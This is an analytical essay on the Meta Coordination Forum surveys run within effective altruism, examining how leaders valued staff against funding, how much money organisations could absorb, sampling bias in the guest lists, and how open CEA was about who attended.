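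David Moss, who wrote the report with Willem Sleegers, replied that the better comparison was with the value of filling a role at all. This gave a ratio of about five for both junior and senior staff, which is a believable number of jobs for one career. Moss added that respondents might have expected recruits to become more productive, or to help the community outside their jobs. Vasco disagreed, saying that the usual alternative to a given hire is a slightly less qualified one, and that respondents were therefore overestimating the benefit of a larger talent pool compared with more funding.

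Moss's ratio can make the answers consistent, but it is appropriate only if runners-up usually find work of similar value. If they don't, Vasco's is closer to the truth. The survey has no evidence on this important point. Rethink Priorities noted that, taken at face value, the answers would seem to justify a budget of $2 million for a project that brings in one typical junior employee a year, though it added that this does not necessarily follow.

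One respondent was especially wary of the monetary values because they had seen little discussion of such estimates and had only minutes to produce their own. They would have preferred a working group to study the question. Moss liked the idea but thought it would be very costly. Moss suspected that if the high values were misleading, this was due more to social desirability (people's tendency to give answers that look good) than to confusion.

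### Why turn so many people away?

Readers of the 2018 survey wondered why organisations that valued their staff so highly were rejecting strong candidates. One commenter, who hired for Rethink Priorities, had more good applicants than the organisation could take on. This commenter felt more constrained by money, management capacity and the risk of growing too fast, and would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. Jon Behar reported that The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, was also overwhelmingly short of money. Another reader worried about people who had believed the talk of talent constraints, aimed for jobs at EA organisations, and then found only a few dozen openings a year.

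80,000 Hours replied within days, and gave a fuller answer in May 2019 in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* It thought the estimates were quite likely to be wrong, since most people had spent only a couple of minutes on them. It also gave reasons why an organisation might value its existing staff highly and still hire slowly. For example, senior managers have already spent time finding and training their current staff, but would have to spend more time on the next recruit.

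The cost of management time can also turn small differences in candidates' productivity into large differences in their value to an employer. In 80,000 Hours' example, supervising any new employee costs $100,000 a year. A candidate who produces $150,000 of value leaves a net gain of $50,000, one who produces $110,000 leaves $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 leaves nothing. The first is 36% more productive than the second but worth five times as much to the employer.

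Another explanation is that some organisations may have put a high price on a member of staff because they could raise money so easily that an extra donation meant little to them. Respondents could have imagined passing the money on to a needier group, but 80,000 Hours doubted that many had. The third of the 2024 questions avoids this problem because the money goes to a major funder of the movement, not to the respondent's employer.

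Respondents to the 2019 survey most often mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and train new people when asked what else constrained them. One said they could hire more researchers if they could supervise them better. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, similarly said on its podcast in 2020 that the movement had first needed money, then talented people, and by then needed specialist skills and the capacity to put people to work.

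Higher pay would not have solved this. One respondent in 2017 guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by only about 10%. An organisation may also have to raise everyone's pay to be fair. If it has ten equally paid staff and offers 10% more to attract an eleventh, matching raises for the other ten add up to a whole extra salary, which roughly doubles the cost of the hire.

Applicants still make the same complaint. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), written by a job-seeker, advised people who were unsure of their fit not to bother applying. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) wrote that each new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials.

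### How much money could they use?

In the 2017 report, 80,000 Hours already warned that organisations doing meta work could run short of money within five years unless they found new donors to match Open Philanthropy's funding. Open Philanthropy generally paid no more than half of an organisation's budget. 80,000 Hours had contacted 22 people who were earning to give and supported these organisations. Together they gave about $11 million a year and expected to give about $39 million a year in five years' time, which meant growth of 28% a year. Many of the organisations were growing by more than 50% a year.

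In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked attendees how large a one-year grant their organisation would receive if a very large new funder kept adding to it until extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was now. The median answer was $5 million and the mean was $7.84 million. The answers totalled $86.25 million, which, divided by the mean, gives just 11 organisations. Rethink Priorities averaged the answers of colleagues from the same organisation, and left out one very large request because the money would have been passed on to other meta organisations.

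The $86.25 million is a generous measure of need because it is the amount these organisations thought they could absorb. It includes spending that would be little more than half as cost-effective as their existing work, and a donor might find a better use for the money elsewhere. The organisations also had an interest in naming a large sum. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with the 2015 view that the movement put too much effort into fundraising. In 2024, the median attendee rated outreach to very rich people at 7.5 times the value of outreach to students at the top 20 universities, the highest median for any group, although some attendees worked in fundraising.

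Rethink Priorities and CEA emailed a shorter survey to about 100 organisations outside the forum to find out whether they had similar needs, and received seven replies. Rethink Priorities thought many of the emails had gone to junk folders. The few organisations that answered the funding question asked for much less, a median of $1 million, probably because they were smaller. They did not put a lower value on their hires, but five answers are very weak evidence about the other 90 or so organisations.

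## Is it a problem that the meeting is closed and its guests are hand-picked?

The choice of guests affects the survey results, probably more in some years than in others. In 2023 the invitees wanted AI to get twice the share of resources that respondents to an open survey wanted, but a year later the two groups were much closer. Critics have complained that CEA keeps some guests' names secret and neglects people who run local groups or work directly on a problem. CEA has accepted several of these criticisms but still chooses the guests itself.

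### Did the sample decide the result?

Jacy Reese took part in the 2017 survey and criticised it when 80,000 Hours published the results. Reese sorted the respondents by employer and counted 14 from organisations doing meta work, 12.5 from organisations focused on the far future, 3 from poverty organisations and 1.5 from animal organisations. (Reese's own employer worked on both animals and the far future, so it counted as half of each.) Reese argued that it was no surprise these people preferred the funds for meta work and the long-term future.

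80,000 Hours had looked for organisations founded or now led by people who identified strongly with effective altruism. Reese thought this rule favoured the far future, because the field is newer and more of its organisations grew out of the movement. Reese also thought the Against Malaria Foundation and The Humane League, an animal charity, belonged to effective altruism as much as some of the far-future groups. 80,000 Hours disagreed about the malaria charity. It was more worried about GiveWell, the charity evaluator, whose staff had cast only one vote for the best fund and given no estimates of how the funds compared.

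The following year 80,000 Hours tested the objection. It gave each organisation one vote, regardless of how many staff had replied, and this did not substantially change its conclusions. It also wrote to 20 people who worked at GiveWell, or at charities recommended by GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators, and who had considered themselves effective altruists before taking the job. Thirteen replied. The table gives the median cost-effectiveness of each fund relative to the EA Community Fund.

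| Fund | Original sample | Animal and poverty staff | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal Welfare | 0.10 | 1.33 | 0.23 |
| Global Development | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

80,000 Hours thought its overall conclusions held up. The order of the funds did stay roughly the same, but the gaps between them changed a lot. A dozen or so extra answers cut the median rating of the Long-Term Future Fund from about 17 times that of the Animal Welfare Fund to about 4 times.

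Still, the new answers are evidence against the idea that everyone simply favoured their own field. Nearly half of the animal and poverty staff (47%) thought the EA Community or Long-Term Future fund was the best of the four. Nobody in the original sample who worked on the long-term future or on building the movement thought direct work on poverty or animals was even equally cost-effective. So some people had apparently been persuaded of longtermism even though their jobs gave them no reason to accept it. But they had joined the movement before they took those jobs, and may have picked up its fashions as well as its arguments. 80,000 Hours itself listed several bad reasons why leaders might have become longtermists, including intellectual fashion and a habit of hiring people who already agreed with them.

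The objection came up again in 2019. One commenter estimated that about half of that year's respondents worked around London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly at organisations focused on longtermism or existential risk. The commenter feared readers would take the 30% share for AI as the view of the movement's leaders in general. CEA replied that it had invited people from some of the missing organisations, but that they had not attended or filled in the survey.

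Dalton conceded much more, writing that CEA "has a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways". One example was an introductory handbook that Dalton had published without consulting enough researchers outside longtermism, and which probably gave too much space to AI safety. Dalton thought the staff's networks and assumptions had probably biased the guest list, and regretted that the survey's title made it seem that readers should adopt the guests' priorities. Dalton suggested that it would be fairer to pay an independent contractor to find and survey people who had spent more than two years comparing causes full-time.

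### Do the guests agree with the most engaged members?

In 2020 Ben Todd defended the forum's results by comparing them with the EA Survey, an open questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism. In the 2019 edition, about 2,100 people rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. Among the 450 or so who chose 5, 48% favoured a longtermist cause, 28% meta work and 24% a near-term cause. The forum's respondents divided resources in similar proportions (54%, 20% and 24%).

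Todd estimated that the movement had about 1,000 people at the highest level of engagement, and concluded that the leaders agreed with this core fairly well. Todd thought the main divide was between the core and people who were new or moderately engaged. Those who rated their engagement as 3 most often chose global poverty (30%) or climate change (20%) as the top cause.

Todd acknowledged that the two surveys had asked different questions. The EA Survey asked respondents for their top cause, while the forum's survey asked for their ideal division of resources. Everyone in a group could agree that AI was the top cause and still want to give it only a third of the money, so similar percentages on the two questions are weaker evidence of agreement than they look.

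Selection also partly determines who counts as highly engaged. The description of level 5 engagement mentioned working at an EA organisation, and many of the forum's guests run such organisations and decide whom to hire. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, who had helped with Todd's data, noted that employment at these organisations and attendance at EA Global both filter for longtermism. Several readers suspected that people who disliked longtermism had drifted away or had started to describe themselves as less engaged.

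Another reader knew many more people who had become longtermists than people who had left the community over longtermism. But one of the doubters said that they might look like a convert themselves, though they were agnostic and had put the community's preferences before their own. Moss cited harder evidence that the views of EA Forum users, another highly engaged group, had moved only slightly towards longtermism since 2017, and that many people reported having switched to longtermist causes. This makes a mass departure after 2017 less likely, though Moss granted that one could have happened earlier. In its report on the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities also warned against inferring too strong a link between involvement and cause preference, because its measures were imperfect.

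Todd's comparison is therefore decent evidence that the 2019 guests resembled the people who had stayed in the movement and become deeply involved. It can't show whether the arguments had persuaded people or whether those who disagreed had left.

### How large is the gap now?

Rethink Priorities made better comparisons possible by putting the forum's own question to the wider community, in a survey that about 600 people took between December 2023 and January 2024. The organisers explained in a comment on *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment* that they had matched the forum's wording. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* reported that respondents gave AI 23.2% of resources on average. The forum's invitees had given it 47% a few months earlier.

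The community gave global health and development 29.7%, about twice the invitees' figure for helping people in the near term, and gave animals 23.8%, about twice the invitees' 12%. Some of the difference may come from the options offered, since the community survey listed farmed and wild animals separately and the forum's survey had a single line for animals. But the options are very unlikely to explain the large gap between the two groups' figures for AI.

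These results also weaken Todd's defence, at least for 2023. Highly engaged respondents gave somewhat more to AI than the rest, but Elsey and Moss found that their answers did not differ dramatically from the overall averages. So that year's invitees must have differed considerably from much of the movement's core too.

About 1,850 people answered the 2024 EA Survey, the most recent edition with published results. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* summarises how they would divide resources among broad areas. The 25 guests who answered Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* divided resources among similar areas.

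| Area | Forum guests, 2024 | Highly engaged EA Survey respondents, 2024 | All EA Survey respondents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 45.2% | 38.9% | 35.0% |
| People in the near term | 22.6% | 29.6% | 36.6% |
| Animals in the near term | 23.8% | 26.1% | 24.3% |

(With the 10% listed for other causes, the last column adds up to about 106%, so at least one of its published figures is wrong.)

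In 2024 the guests' answers were much closer to those of the highly engaged respondents, and with only 25 guests, chance could explain a difference of six or seven points. The guests gave animals almost the same share as the EA Survey's respondents did. The clearest remaining difference is that respondents overall gave 14 points more to global poverty and other near-term help for people than the guests did. Both the guests and the question had changed since 2023, so the smaller gap does not show that the movement's leaders had moved towards its members.

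CEA also tried to consult the community. Its 2023 announcement invited readers to answer many of the questions it had asked the invitees, and 36 people did. The organisers thought this group was probably unrepresentative. That seems right, since readers who answer a survey about a leaders' meeting are likely to have unusually strong opinions about it. A forum user later asked readers the invitees' questions in *Community polls for the community*, but most of the polls closed earlier than the user had intended.

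### Should CEA name everyone who comes?

In 2019 CEA published the employers of most survey respondents but no list of the people or organisations it had invited. A reader listed organisations and asked which had been invited. Employees of LessWrong and Rethink Charity said theirs had not, although both had been represented in earlier years. CEA declined to answer for the others. It explained that some organisations did not want public ties to effective altruism, and that if it answered only for the rest, readers could work out which organisations it was protecting.

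The reader doubted that this was the real reason, since nearly all the organisations were openly part of the movement. The reader thought CEA should either keep such a meeting secret or disclose it fully. CEA said it had planned to answer for every organisation until one asked it not to. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought it would be a shame if an all-or-nothing rule stopped CEA from sharing what it learned at meetings.

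Four years later CEA published a partial guest list, which left 12 of the 43 expected guests unnamed. By then the collapse of FTX had made secrecy harder to defend. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that about half of respondents had concerns about the movement's meta organisations and their leaders because of the crisis. A year later, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) found that average satisfaction with the community had fallen slightly, from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10. It sorted respondents' written concerns into categories, one of which included leaders' lack of accountability and transparency, and the centralisation of power.

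One commenter on *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* thought it wrong for people to direct important decisions "from the shadows", even if they preferred it that way. Others suggested that guests might fear for their reputations after FTX or need to work with people who distrusted effective altruism. The first commenter replied that such guests could choose not to attend.

The critic repeated the objection under *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, when 8 of the 39 guests were unnamed. Another commenter answered that most of these people's influence came from their work outside the meeting, so excluding them would only inconvenience them, and asked which scandal a list of names would have prevented. A third thought secrecy generally lets problems grow, but agreed that naming guests would not help in most cases. CEA replied that some valuable guests would not come if it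 named them. It offered to tell guests about the benefits of being named at the point when they accepted their invitations.

A guest list would mainly help outsiders spot conflicts of interest, such as a guest who stood to profit from something the movement was promoting. It would not have exposed the fraud at FTX, whose founder was already famous. The named guests did receive some scrutiny over possible conflicts. One reader worried that Kelsey Piper's presence at the 2024 meeting might undermine Piper's work as a journalist, and another replied that Piper would bring a useful perspective on the EA brand. CEA could allow more of this scrutiny by listing the types of employer the private guests came from, without naming anyone.

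CEA's disclosure of what happened at the meetings has been less consistent. *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* shows that CEA followed that year's meeting with write-ups of the invitees' survey, their ideas for projects, the community's answers and the views of AI safety experts, though it dropped the promised list of projects without owners. A year later it published a much shorter summary, by Solar, and a reader commented that they missed the concrete reporting of the year before. The 2024 survey results appeared at the end of January 2025, about four months after the meeting and after another reader had asked where they were. Even if long reports attract few readers, a few paragraphs on what the guests discussed would have taken CEA little effort.

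### Who was missing?

The most detailed complaints about the 2023 guests came from people who ran national and city groups. The co-leader of the Dutch organisation asked why CEA had not invited more group organisers. A regional organiser argued that nobody on the public list had done the job that year, and that experience of it went out of date quickly because the movement had changed so much since FTX. Regional organisers talk to members all the time, so they hear early what members think of current events and what help they need. Another commenter could identify only two guests who had built groups outside the English-speaking world, although about 40% of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey lived in non-English-speaking countries.

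CEA replied that it had invited a few people with experience of local groups, some of whom could not come or did not want to be named. It said it might not have got the balance right, and offered to pass the regional organiser's views on to the guests. Commenters also proposed that local groups elect one or two representatives, or that CEA choose a few ordinary members at random. Either method would have brought in guests whom CEA had not hand-picked.

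Animal advocates had a similar complaint. One commenter said Lewis Bollard was the only publicly named guest they could find who worked mainly on animals, and doubted that animals made up so little of the movement's meta work. Another replied that most guests did meta work for several causes, and that CEA had also left out many people who built up the field of AI safety. Where guests work is also an imperfect guide to their priorities. In the 2024 survey, guests allotted nearly a quarter of resources to animals, although few of those publicly named worked mainly on them.

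In 2024 Indahouse objected that the guests were nearly all from meta or large organisations, when much of the movement's good came from people working directly on problems. Another reader, Larks, thought this was to be expected at a meta forum. Indahouse answered that a meeting about meta issues, unlike a meeting for meta workers, needs to include other people. This is a reasonable point about a meeting on funding and the EA brand, since both affect charities that had no part in the discussion.

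Ollie Base replied that CEA had invited people who worked on those two issues because direct work depends on them, and that other CEA events were for direct work. Indahouse also asked why CEA had not consulted the community about the agenda. Base said the organisers had deliberately decided not to, though they were not confident this was right. They had relied on what CEA's staff and the guests already heard from the community, which is a poor way to find out what the staff and guests have missed.

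### Influence without a vote

These omissions matter mainly because the meeting can influence the movement. CEA says the forum makes no collective decisions, but it wrote in the 2023 announcement that the meeting might shape the strategies of the movement and related communities. It also acknowledged that the meeting could further entrench the guests' roles by building trust among them. This can happen without collective decisions, since people who meet privately every year are likely to think of each other when they have a job to fill or a project to fund.

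The invitees' answers in 2023 suggest that Open Philanthropy's money gave it more influence than CEA got from hosting the meeting. In an anonymous questionnaire, they rated how much their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to CEA. Only 23 of the 45 invitees replied, and some invitees worked for Open Philanthropy or CEA, so the exact averages are unreliable. But the difference is large, and anonymity made it easier to admit to deference.

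Open Philanthropy was well represented at the forum. Its leader, Alexander Berger, was on the public guest list in both 2023 and 2024, and two of its grantmakers had advised CEA on whom to invite in 2023. An organisation that depends on Open Philanthropy's grants has good reason to listen to such guests, whether or not the forum votes on anything.

Yet the invitees did not generally think of themselves as running the movement. They leaned towards agreeing that it had a leadership vacuum someone needed to fill (an average of 4.85 out of 7), although several found the statement confusing. Three also worried that the movement relied too heavily on Open Philanthropy or had too few funders. Inviting more local organisers would not change that dependence, because those organisers would have to apply to the same funders.
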